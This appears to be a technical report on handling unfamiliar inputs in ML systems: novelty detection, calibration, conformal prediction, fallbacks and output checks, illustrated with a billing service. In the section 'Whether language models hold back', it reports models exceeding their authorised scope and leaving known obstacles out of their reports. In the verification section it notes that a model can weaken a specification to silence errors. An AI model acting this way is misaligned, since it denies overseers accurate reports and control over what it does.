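In the billing service, customers on the new tariff often word their questions the same way as other customers, so the detector also needs account data, such as the tariff code, the date of the last change and the meter type. An ordinary software rule can then flag every request from a customer whose tariff isn't in the confirmed records, without using a learned score. Such rules work only for conditions that software can look up. Recognising a legal complaint, for example, takes a learned component, and the National Academies warn that a check on the operating domain inherits the errors of any learned component it relies on.

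### Limits of learned features

The National Academies call deep-learning systems "lazy" because they learn to represent only what the training task requires. If a new class differs from the known ones in a way that never varied in training, the model may represent it as it would a known class. Li and colleagues trained a small model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and using Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

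To find out how much a better score could recover, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images. Real detectors can't train on the novel images, so the errors that remained were a fair estimate of what the features lack. On a hard test set, more than 5% remained even with the largest model, which had trained on internet-scale data. Features irrelevant to the particular kind of novelty also make detection worse. Using the novel images to choose the most useful features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by over ten percentage points on average, but the features chosen for one set made detection worse on others.

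Scores based on uncertainty also distinguish poorly between hard inputs and novel ones. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects and have several correct labels, so a good classifier should be uncertain about them. The scores separated those photographs from novel images with an AUROC of only about 60%. A customer message that asks for both a refund and a change of address could be wrongly flagged as novel for the same reason. Ensembles have a further weakness. With more training data, the plausible models converge and disagree less on all inputs, including novel ones. Li and colleagues tested an approximate equivalent of an ensemble and found that detection got worse as the amount of familiar data grew.

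Training a model on examples of unfamiliar inputs helps it detect only inputs similar to those examples. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "something else". The model then put bottles and cans in the third class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Another technique, outlier exposure, trains a model to make low-confidence predictions on a broad set of unrelated images. Li and colleagues found that it improved detection on most of their test sets but lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than ten percentage points.

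Li and colleagues conclude that using a model trained only on familiar data to detect novelty is fundamentally misconceived. That seems too strong as engineering advice. The detector that missed 1.2% of the plants would be useful, and so would one that catches only inputs very different from the training data. But the 2026 results support their conclusion for new classes closely related to the known ones. They are also right that detecting novelty is sometimes the wrong goal. For example, a question full of spelling mistakes may look novel, but the service should simply answer it.

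### When detection can be learned at all

Better features might help, but some limits hold for any method. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) used learning theory to study the problem in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. They call detection learnable if a single method, trained only on familiar examples, has an expected error that approaches the best achievable as the number of examples grows. This must hold for every pair of familiar and novel distributions under consideration.

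Their extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves that this is impossible if the pairs are unrestricted, because the two distributions may overlap and an input that both can produce has no single right answer. Even when overlap is ruled out, detection across all pairs is learnable with standard fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Detection can be learnable under stronger conditions, for instance when novel images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. The practical advice is to design different detectors for different situations rather than expect a universal one.

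*GradPCA* (2025) states a related theorem that for any detector, there is some distribution of novel inputs on which it does no better than guessing. If a detector passes 95% of familiar inputs, for example, we can choose a novel distribution so that it also passes 95% of those inputs. It then flags 5% of each, so an alarm doesn't help distinguish novel inputs from familiar ones.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives more hopeful results. It allows a weaker guarantee, under which the method eventually reaches the required accuracy but no one can state in advance how many examples it will need. Even then, ruling out overlap between familiar and novel inputs isn't enough to make detection learnable, which disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper. But detection becomes learnable if every novel input lies more than some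 known distance τ from every familiar one. The method accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training example, so it rejects every novel input and, as examples accumulate, accepts nearly all familiar ones. If the familiar region also has a limited size, a fixed number of examples is enough, so the stronger guarantee holds.

This is a nearest-neighbour detector, and engineers can design the system to meet the theorem's condition. If the detector compares only text, the distance between an old-tariff question and a new-tariff question can be zero. Adding the tariff code creates the gap that the theorem requires. The company cannot learn from any of these theorems how often its future novel inputs will leave such a gap.

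### Choosing a threshold and testing it

The choice of threshold should rest on familiar inputs alone, since those are the ones the company has in quantity. Known novelties serve first to compare scores and then, with different kinds, to test the result. For the billing service, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Set aside 4,000 recent familiar requests that the detector has not trained on, half for setting the threshold and half for checking it.
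2. List the known kinds of novelty and split the list by kind. Withdrawn tariffs and messages in Welsh might go to development, with payments for solar power and business accounts held out.
3. Compare candidate scores on the development kinds and choose one.
4. Sort the first 2,000 familiar requests by score and place the threshold so that the most unusual 100, or 5%, would raise an alarm.
5. Count the false alarms among the other 2,000.
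6. Run the detector once on the held-out kinds and record the detection rate for each kind separately.
7. Multiply the rates by the expected daily numbers of familiar and novel requests, as in the table of alarms above.

Liu and colleagues also set their threshold on familiar data. Step 5 uses a separate count because the false-alarm rate on new requests will differ somewhat from the rate on the requests used to set the threshold. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) reports this achieved rate alongside AUROC and FPR95, which measure only how well a detector separates novel inputs from familiar ones. With 2,000 requests and a true rate of 5%, chance alone moves the measured rate by about one percentage point either way, so a company that must stay under 5% would do better to aim for 4%.

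Splitting by kind matters because requests of the same kind resemble one another. If the team splits individual requests at random, questions about the same withdrawn tariff end up on both sides, and the test shows only that the detector recognises kinds of request it has already been given. Separate rates matter because an average can hide a failure on one kind. If five kinds are equally common, a detector that catches everything in four and nothing in the fifth averages 80%, the same as one that catches 80% of each, but it leaves a whole class of customers unprotected.

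The usual formula for the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives about 2.8 percentage points for a rate of 80% on 200 novel requests, so the 95% margin is about 5.5 points either way. That margin covers only further requests of the same kinds. The Fi-ImageNet-1k images come from 522 classes, but a billing team may have only half a dozen kinds of novelty to test on, so its uncertainty about the next kind is much larger than the formula implies. Once the team has used the held-out results to improve the detector, those kinds become development data and the next test needs new ones.

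*Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) suggests also testing such monitors on artificially altered data. For a billing service, that could mean replacing real tariff names with invented ones. The paper also recommends logging the monitor's inputs and decisions, looking for failures it missed, and recalibrating it at set intervals. It illustrates this framework but doesn't measure how well it works.

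The billing detector misses 40 novel requests a day among the 9,350 it doesn't flag, or about one in 234. A weekly random sample of 100 unflagged requests would contain no novel ones about two times in three. Staff would have to read about 700 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

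## Responding to unfamiliar inputs

Developers can prepare a system for unfamiliar inputs by training the model to work on a wider range of inputs, or by making the system detect when it is beyond its limits and act cautiously.

The choice between making a model more robust and making it more cautious depends mainly on whether the system has the information it needs to find the right answer. A more robust model is enough to handle a misspelled question about a familiar tariff. But if the service has never received the prices for a customer's tariff, even a more robust model would lack the information to answer, so the service should be cautious until someone adds them. Caution also takes up staff time on every request, while wider training is expensive at first but costs little afterwards. This favours training for common kinds of unfamiliar input and caution for rare or dangerous ones.

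### Training for a wider range of inputs

The most direct method is to collect more diverse data, for instance from several hospitals, cities or seasons, so that a pattern found in only one of them is less useful to the model. Augmentation creates more examples by altering existing ones, for instance by adding fog to a photograph or spelling mistakes to a request. Developers can also use it to break misleading patterns. The bear detector that relied on snow would have had to learn something else if its training set had included bears on grass and dogs on snow. The National Academies recommend altering backgrounds in this way for testing and making similar changes to the training data. Developers must also make sure that the answer paired with each altered example is still correct, since changing "March" to "April" in a billing question, for example, usually changes the correct reply.

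A third method changes what training tries to minimise. If L_g is the model's average loss (its measured error) on group g, and p_g is that group's share of the data, then

ordinary training: minimise Σ_g p_g · L_g

worst-group training: minimise max_g L_g

The training program repeatedly measures each group's loss and gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. For example, worst-group training might change the earlier model's error rate from 2% to 4% on common cases and from 30% to 10% on rare ones.

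| Share of rare cases | Error, ordinary training | Error, worst-group training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| 9% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 7.6% | 5.2% |

Worst-group training makes the model worse on ordinary traffic but better once rare cases exceed about 9% of the traffic. It also keeps the overall error rate at or below 10% however the mix of groups changes, because an average of the groups' rates can't exceed the highest group's rate. This limit holds only for groups the developers have listed, which don't include a new tariff, and only while the cases within each group stay the same.

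The National Academies warn that a single model built to withstand every distribution may be so conservative that it performs poorly. They expect better results from combining several models or switching between them as conditions change. Test-time training goes further by adjusting a model's weights on incoming inputs, which makes it a form of learning from use.

Robustness to artificial changes is weak evidence of robustness to natural ones. Engineers can prove that some small networks keep the same output under every pixel change below a given size, but a National Academies committee notes that simple image changes often can't represent a change in the weather. Even on artificial changes, the committee found that accuracy had not risen much above 70% on RobustBench, which tests image classifiers against deliberately misleading alterations. It also describes a robot whose success at grasping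 objects dropped drastically when the scene or the shape of its gripper changed.

Developers have to measure performance under natural shifts directly, by keeping a whole hospital, season or tariff out of training and testing on it. If augmentation lowers the error rate from 30% to 10% on photographs with artificial fog, but only from 30% to 25% on photographs taken in real fog, then only a quarter of the gain has carried over.

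The two strategies can also conflict. Outlier exposure, for example, improved detection but lowered accuracy on altered images.

### Unfamiliar games

Language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to find a task that doesn't appear there in some form. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, therefore uses invented games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that an agent enters a turn-based puzzle world without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve every game. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a human baseline, not just on the share of games it solves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

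Scores rose quickly during 2026:

| Month | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) gives the March figure, which was the best of any frontier model at the benchmark's release. The July figure appears in a post by Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents. ARC Prize measured both September scores.

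The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations by replacing earlier material with a summary.

OpenAI reports that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action in the official harness and had to work out the game again. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the model also lost its oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize found the same effect in its own tests of Astra. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best score in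 the Standard harness.

Comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is therefore wrong, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW made this comparison in its launch coverage, as it admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%. By November, a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). TecStudio says ARC Prize confirmed the score but doesn't name the harness, so the improvement on GPT-6 Astra could be either 0.1 or about 37 percentage points.

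These results show that a current agent can work out unfamiliar rules if it can experiment and remember what it has learned. In the Provider Adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize says that the games have fixed, closed-ended rules and don't represent the complexity of the real world. A wrong move in a game uses up one action, and the agent can see what happened. A deployed billing service can't learn the refund rules by paying refunds to see which are allowed, and a customer who gets a wrong answer may never report it.

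Scores on tests that resemble office work are lower. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives GPT-6 Astra 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer, 59.3% on the office tasks of Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests automating a workflow. Those tasks are long as well as unfamiliar, so the scores don't isolate the effect of novelty. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's figure that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, which means it got more than a third of them wrong at least once.

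### Calibration

To act cautiously, a system needs an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose a mistaken refund costs £200 and passing a request to staff costs £2. The system should decide on a refund itself only if its chance of error is below 1%. This rule works only if decisions with a stated confidence of 99% are right 99 times in 100.

Calibration is this agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency:

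P(answer is right | stated confidence = p) = p

Neural networks often need a correction to make their confidence match their accuracy. Temperature scaling, one of the simplest, divides every logit by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. In the earlier example, logits of 10 and 4 gave the first class a probability of 99.75%. With T = 2, the logits become 5 and 2, and the probability falls to 95.3%. Developers choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit a set of cases with known answers. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the classifier makes the same choices with different confidence.

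Because T is a single number, a small calibration set is enough to fit it. The National Academies add that a system can keep adjusting T in operation if the right answers arrive soon. A car's sensors show within seconds where a pedestrian went, but a billing company may wait weeks for a complaint.

Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for deciding when to withhold an answer. The billing service answers 92% of requests correctly, so reporting 92% confidence in every answer would make it perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone find the wrong answers. Calibration also depends on the mix of requests. If novel requests grew from 2% to 20% of the total, the service would get only about 84% right while still reporting 92% confidence.

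### Answering selectively

Selective answering means giving an answer only when the system's confidence in it reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the share of requests answered and, if correct answers tend to get higher confidence scores than wrong ones, also lowers the error rate among the answers given. Plotting the error rate against the share answered shows how many requests must go unanswered to reach a given error rate.

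Suppose the billing team ranks a day's 10,000 requests by confidence and obtains these results:

| Requests answered | Wrong answers | Error rate | Requests passed to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | 8% | 0 |
| 9,000 | 300 | 3.3% | 1,000 |
| 8,000 | 80 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 6,000 | 12 | 0.2% | 4,000 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 0.1% | 6,000 |

To reach its limit of 1 wrong answer per 1,000 delivered, the company would have to pass 6,000 requests a day to staff, who can handle only 2,000. If it passes 2,000, the error rate is still ten times the limit. A perfect confidence score would rank all 800 wrong answers last, so the service could answer 9,200 requests without an error. A score unrelated to whether answers are correct would leave the error rate at 8% at any threshold. The company needs a score much closer to perfect or an additional check on the answers.

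The curve describes only the traffic the team measured it on. If the model assigns high confidence to wrong answers about a new tariff, those errors appear among the answered requests at every threshold.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The National Academies illustrate it with photographs of a fox squirrel, where each set of animal names contains the right one. The method does not assume that the model is accurate, but an inaccurate model produces larger sets.

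The billing company could use it on the classifier that sorts requests by subject. Suppose it wants the set to contain the right subject 95% of the time, so the permitted error rate α is 0.05:

1. Take 1,000 recent requests whose subjects staff have confirmed and which the classifier has not trained on.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the right subject. A high score means that the right subject looked unlikely.
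3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 951st as the cutoff, q.
4. For a new request, include every subject whose score is at most q.

The cutoff is the 951st score for a simple reason. Add the new request to the 1,000 others. If all 1,001 are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new request's score has the same chance of taking any rank from 1 to 1,001 (assuming no ties). The probability that it is no larger than the kth smallest calibration score is therefore

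P(s_new ≤ s_(k)) = k / (n + 1)

Coverage, the probability that the set contains the right subject, is k/(n + 1), so k must be at least (n + 1)(1 − α) for coverage to be at least 1 − α. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, this minimum is 1,001 × 0.95 = 950.95, which rounds up to 951. Using the 951st score gives coverage of 951/1,001, just over 95%, while the 950th would give 94.9%.

Suppose q is 0.85, so the set includes every subject with a probability of at least 15%. If the classifier assigns 70% to refunds, 20% to payments and 10% to tariffs, the set contains refunds and payments, and the service can ask the customer which she means. If the set has only one member, the service can proceed. If the set is empty or has many members, the service can refer the request to staff.

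The 95% is an average over all requests and possible calibration sets, so it doesn't apply to each kind of request separately. Novel requests make up 2% of the traffic, so the prediction sets could be wrong for all of them and still reach 95% overall if they were right for 97% of familiar requests.

Distribution shift breaks the exchangeability assumption. If the new tariff makes the right subject look unlikely, new requests tend to rank high instead of being equally likely to take any rank. If half the new-tariff requests score above 0.85, coverage for them is 50%, and the calculation on old requests does not show this.

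### Correcting the coverage as conditions change

An adaptive version adjusts the permitted error rate after each request:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − error(t))

Here α is the target error rate, α(t) is the rate used to set the cutoff for request t, and γ controls the size of each step. error(t) is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.0095, which makes later sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.0005. Nineteen successes cancel one miss, so the adjustments balance when one set in 20 misses the right answer.

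Adding up the adjustments over T requests shows what the method guarantees:

average error − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT)

When α(t) falls to zero or below, the set includes every possible answer, so it can't miss and α(t) rises again. When α(t) reaches 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and α(t) falls. α(t) therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as T grows. Starting from α(1) = 0.05, the average error lies within 96/T of the target, which is nearly ten percentage points after 1,000 requests and about one after 10,000. The result requires no assumption about the distribution of requests, so it holds through any shift.

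But the guarantee covers only the long-run average. The sets could omit the right answer to every question about one tariff and still meet the average by being unnecessarily large for other questions. The method also needs the right answer for every request, but the billing company's staff confirm only some of them. And the guarantee holds only if the set of all possible answers contains the right one, which it doesn't when a request concerns a subject missing from the classifier's list. Adding "none of these" to the list restores the guarantee, but the service still needs a way to answer those requests.

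### Choosing a fallback

When the system isn't sure enough to act normally, it should usually begin with the cheapest fallback that could resolve the problem:

1. Gather more information. The billing service looks up the customer's tariff and reads the current price list.
2. Take a reversible action. An agent editing files works on a copy, and the billing service drafts a reply for staff to send.
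3. Ask. The service asks which bill the customer means.
4. Switch to a simpler, proven controller. Ordinary software lists the charges on the bill without trying to explain them.
5. Refer the case to a person, within the limits of staff capacity.
6. Stop or refuse.

The order can change with the application. A question costs little in a chat but may be impossible at 70 miles an hour.

Acting cautiously can also give a system time to gather information. Like the delivery cart, a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down, and the National Academies add that at night it could turn up its headlights. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 40 metres to stop, so it has 60 metres, or 3 seconds, to identify the object before it must brake. If it first slows gently to 10 metres per second, at 2 metres per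 second squared, it has 6.5 seconds to identify the object and still has room to stop.

Switching to a simpler controller serves a similar purpose. Neural networks can learn to control a machine very effectively, but the committee warns that they may also behave unstably and cause crashes. An engineer can therefore keep a well-understood conventional controller ready to take over. The switch must happen while that controller can still recover. If it can keep a drone level only at tilts of up to 30 degrees, taking over at 50 degrees is too late. The alarm threshold therefore depends on what the conventional controller can handle as well as on the detector.

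Stopping can itself be dangerous. It is easy to refuse to operate outside the operating domain before a journey starts, but if a car meets fog on a motorway and stops in its lane, another vehicle may hit it from behind. Driving slowly to the next lay-by may be safer, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. If a software agent stops halfway through moving customers' records to a new database, some customers may have two accounts and others none. And if the billing service refuses to help someone whose electricity will be cut off tomorrow, that may do more harm than an imperfect answer.

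Developers need to decide in advance which states are safe and how the system can reach one from any situation. A self-driving car might have to keep enough braking power and working sensors to reach the side of the road. An agent that moves records might save a copy at each stage so that it can undo an unfinished move. For urgent billing requests, the fallback could be a telephone line that staff answer at all hours, and the company would have to test that line as thoroughly as the model.

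### Whether language models hold back

A fallback is useful only if the model uses it when it should. OpenAI ran a related test of whether its models go beyond their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. These results come from the company's own test and are only indirect evidence, because a model could stay within scope and still invent a result instead of admitting failure.

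The record since then is mixed. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Staff who rely on such reports may not learn that they need to step in. TecStudio relays the opposite complaint from some users, that GPT-6.2 Astra interrupted long tasks to ask odd questions. These complaints are anecdotal, but unnecessary questions are a real problem, and people learn to ignore a system's questions when it asks too many.

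A test of whether a system declines when it should therefore needs both requests the system can answer and requests it can't, with a separate error rate for each. The billing team could take 200 questions about known tariffs and remove the price list for half of them. A service that always refuses would make no errors on the 100 questions without prices but would fail the other 100.

Scoring matters as well. If a right answer earns one point and both wrong answers and refusals earn nothing, guessing always pays. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, answering pays only when the probability p of being right satisfies

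p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 9, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. To match the billing company's limit of 1 wrong answer in 1,000, c would have to be 999.

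## Choosing how to check outputs

Relying on the model's confidence alone would send staff three times as many requests as they can handle, so the billing company also has to check the answers. It can't instead prove before deployment that the model can't make certain mistakes, because nobody knows how to do this for large models.

### Proofs about a network

A proof about a network covers every input in a stated region. For an image classifier, the region might be every picture whose colour values differ from those of a given photograph by at most 1/255 of their range, and the property might be that the predicted class stays the same. Verification software usually works with ranges:

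1. Take the lowest and highest value of each input in the region.
2. Calculate, layer by layer, the range of values that each neuron could produce.
3. If the right class is certain to score higher than every other class, the proof is complete.
4. Otherwise, split the problem into smaller cases and repeat the calculation for each.

Splitting is necessary because the calculated ranges are often too wide. Suppose two neurons pass on the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one's output from the other's. The result is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two neurons separately gives a range of −1 to 1. Splitting the input range in half narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5. Each round of splitting can double the number of cases, so 30 rounds can produce about a billion. The National Academies identify this exponential growth as an obstacle even for medium-sized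 networks.

The largest network in the latest annual verification competition was an image classifier with 138 million weights (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Other designs are harder to verify. One set of problems used vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models, but the people who proposed the problems had cut the networks down to at most 76,000 weights. A sentence classifier had 4,000 weights and took 30 numbers as its input. The proofs about it cover a box around the numerical versions of a sentence's paraphrases, so they don't apply to a paraphrase outside the box.

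The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, by either proof or counterexample. But networks whose behavior can be proved tend to be less accurate. When developers trained one design to withstand changes of 8/255 instead of 2/255, its ordinary accuracy fell from 83.5% to 57.2%, and the software could certify correct answers for only 35.5% of the test images. The tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 entrants returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample.

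The National Academies conclude that existing methods can't scale to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models. Most systems therefore check individual outputs. Ordinary software can confirm that three charges total £84 just by adding them, however large the model that wrote the answer. But the result covers only that answer, so the check has to run every time.

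### What an acceptance establishes

| Check | An acceptance establishes that | Main cost | Typical miss | Fitting task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range rules | The output has the required form and possible values | Writing the rules | £48 instead of £84 | Dates, amounts, account numbers |
| Execution and tests | The program runs and gives the expected results on the test inputs | Writing tests and running code safely | A fault on any other input | Code, database queries |
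| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | Writing the statement and the proof | A statement that differs from the intention | Mathematics, short critical programs |
| Comparison with sources | Each claim matches a record or passage | Keeping the sources current | A source that is outdated or concerns another customer | Prices, policies |
| Agreement among samples | The model usually gives this answer | One model run per sample | A mistake the model makes consistently | Calculations with a short answer |
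| Trained verifier | The output resembles ones that people marked as right | Labelled examples | An unfamiliar kind of error | Narrow tasks in large numbers |
| Judge | A language model rated the output highly enough | One or more model runs | A fluent mistake | Relevance, completeness, tone |
| Human review | A person approved the output | Skilled time | A fault overlooked in haste | Rare, costly or disputed cases |

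Tests need a known right answer, which a deployed system often lacks. A partial substitute is to change the input and check whether the output moves in the right direction. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) applies this to language models that turn a written planning problem into equations for a solver. Each number in the problem has a role, such as a budget or a cost per trip. A plan to meet zero demand should cost nothing, and a larger budget should never make the best plan worse. If doubling the budget does make it worse, the equations must be wrong, even though nobody knows the right ones.

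Li and Hai tested this on 326 correct models and on versions with deliberate errors. The checks raised no false alarms on the correct models, whereas an earlier method, which flags a model if its result barely changes, raised them on 54.9%. The new checks caught 56.1% of the main formulation errors, using about 25 solver runs of a few milliseconds each. They also caught 40.4% of the errors that left the final value unchanged, which comparison with a known answer would miss. They can't detect some errors, such as a missing limit that doesn't affect the plan in any of the tests.

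Avoiding false alarms depends on knowing each number's role. In the tests on correct models, people annotated the roles, but in deployment a language model has to extract them from the text. When Li and Hai examined flagged models whose final value was right, they traced only 23.2% of the flags to real defects. Errors in extracting the roles seem to account for much of the rest, and an extra consistency check removed most of those.

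The billing company could use similar tests on software that calculates bills. Using more electricity at the same prices must not lower the bill, and two customers with identical records must owe the same amount.

### When a model writes the check

Programs that check outputs are reliable but limited, while language models can judge almost anything but make more mistakes. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) tries to combine their strengths by having a language model write many small checking programs and then searching for the set that best predicts whether an output is right. In the best case, the chosen set's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100, was 55 points higher than that of the model's first set. A gain this large suggests that the first set can be very poor.

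*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models write such programs for agents' work. For each of 222 tasks, 19 models received the instructions and environment and had to write a program that would accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The researchers then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden cases, including unusual but valid solutions and deliberate attempts to fool the check.

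GPT-6 Astra did best overall in the harness used for all 19 models. Its programs rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions but accepted only 67.4% of valid ones. Every model accepted valid solutions less reliably than it rejected invalid ones. In the records the researchers analysed, at least 88% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. A developer can detect such a program by running it on one answer known to be correct. Finding subtler faults requires several correct answers that differ in wording or method.

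Checks written by people need the same scrutiny. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and dropped 45 because the original checks were faulty. In 35 of these, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

### The specification gap

A formal proof is the strongest check on a single output, because a small program called a proof checker can confirm every step. Lean is a widely used system for writing and checking such proofs. But a proof establishes only the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant (the specification gap).

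Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts a list, and writes the requirement for the output y as

y_i ≤ y_(i+1) for every i

A program that always returns an empty list provably meets the requirement that its output be sorted. The programmer also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. Similarly, a proof that a bill's total equals the sum of its listed charges still holds if the bill lists one charge twice.

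In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. The company warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. If a result has a Lean proof, mathematicians don't have to check each step, but they still have to check that the formal theorem and its definitions match the claim in the manuscript. That is usually much less work than checking the whole argument.

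The risk grows when a model writes the specification too. *TrustedCode* (2026) describes a system in which a language model translates AI-written Python code into a program with a specification that a verification tool can check, then revises the translation whenever the tool reports errors. If the model infers the requirement from the code, a bug in the code can become part of the requirement. The model can also remove an error message by weakening the requirement. Developers can reduce both risks by settling the requirement before anyone writes the code, and by testing the requirement on programs they know to be wrong, such as the one that returns an empty list.

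An informal proof leaves even more to check. Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, used three workflows to have Claude Opus 4.8 design a particular kind of payment rule for an economics problem. None produced that kind of rule, perhaps because it doesn't exist. In one workflow, a second model tried to refute the first and exposed three false claims. The most polished result came from a workflow with no outside check. This is a single example run by one person, so it shows only that such failures happen.

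### Samples, trained verifiers and judges

Checking whether sampled answers agree works when a model's errors are random. If each answer independently has an 80% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. But if the model has only last year's price, all five answers may give that price.

Judges can also share mistakes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of scientific papers with help from 45 expert scientists. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI reviewer. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. These results favour using an AI judge alongside people. A second AI judge may add much less than its cost suggests, particularly if it runs on a similar model.

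Judges also struggle to separate outputs of similar quality. A judge that gives marks from 1 to 5 will often give two answers the same mark. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use the probability the model assigns to each possible mark g:

score = Σ_g p(g) · g

Suppose the judge assigns one answer a 60% probability of a 5 and a 40% probability of a 4, and assigns another answer 90% and 10% for the same marks. An ordinary judge gives both answers a 5, but weighting each mark by its probability gives scores of 4.6 and 4.9. The method also averages over repeated runs and over separate criteria, such as whether the output meets the specification and whether the logs contain errors.

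In one example, Kwok and colleagues compared a right and a wrong solution to a database task 100 times. The ordinary judge rated the right solution higher 12 times and tied the two 88 times. Breaking the ties with a coin flip would have made it right about 56 times. With the new score, which uses a 20-point scale, the right solution rated higher 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. The new score was right more often, but it replaced many ties with confident-looking mistakes. Averaging more runs wouldn't fix a mistake that the judge makes consistently.

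On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% on a single attempt. Using the new score to choose among five attempts raised this to 86.5%, a gain of 3.4 points out of a possible 9. Picking a correct attempt whenever there was one would have reached 92.1%. In the other 7.9% of tasks, all five attempts were wrong, and the method still chose one. A billing service could use the score to pick the best of several drafts, but it would also need to set a minimum score and send nothing if no draft reached it.

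Training a verifier for one task doesn't guarantee a better result. On videos of robots, a method without this training picked the more successful attempt 87.4% of the time, compared with 81.4% for a verifier trained on about 45,000 robot episodes. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the untrained method used a much larger model.

### Human review

Human review is often the last check, but it weakens when the volume of work grows faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined a software company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. The study covered 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

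| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed automatically by AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so the figures don't prove that they became careless. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, although that measure misses many defects. The company was unusually keen on AI and set no limits on its use, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

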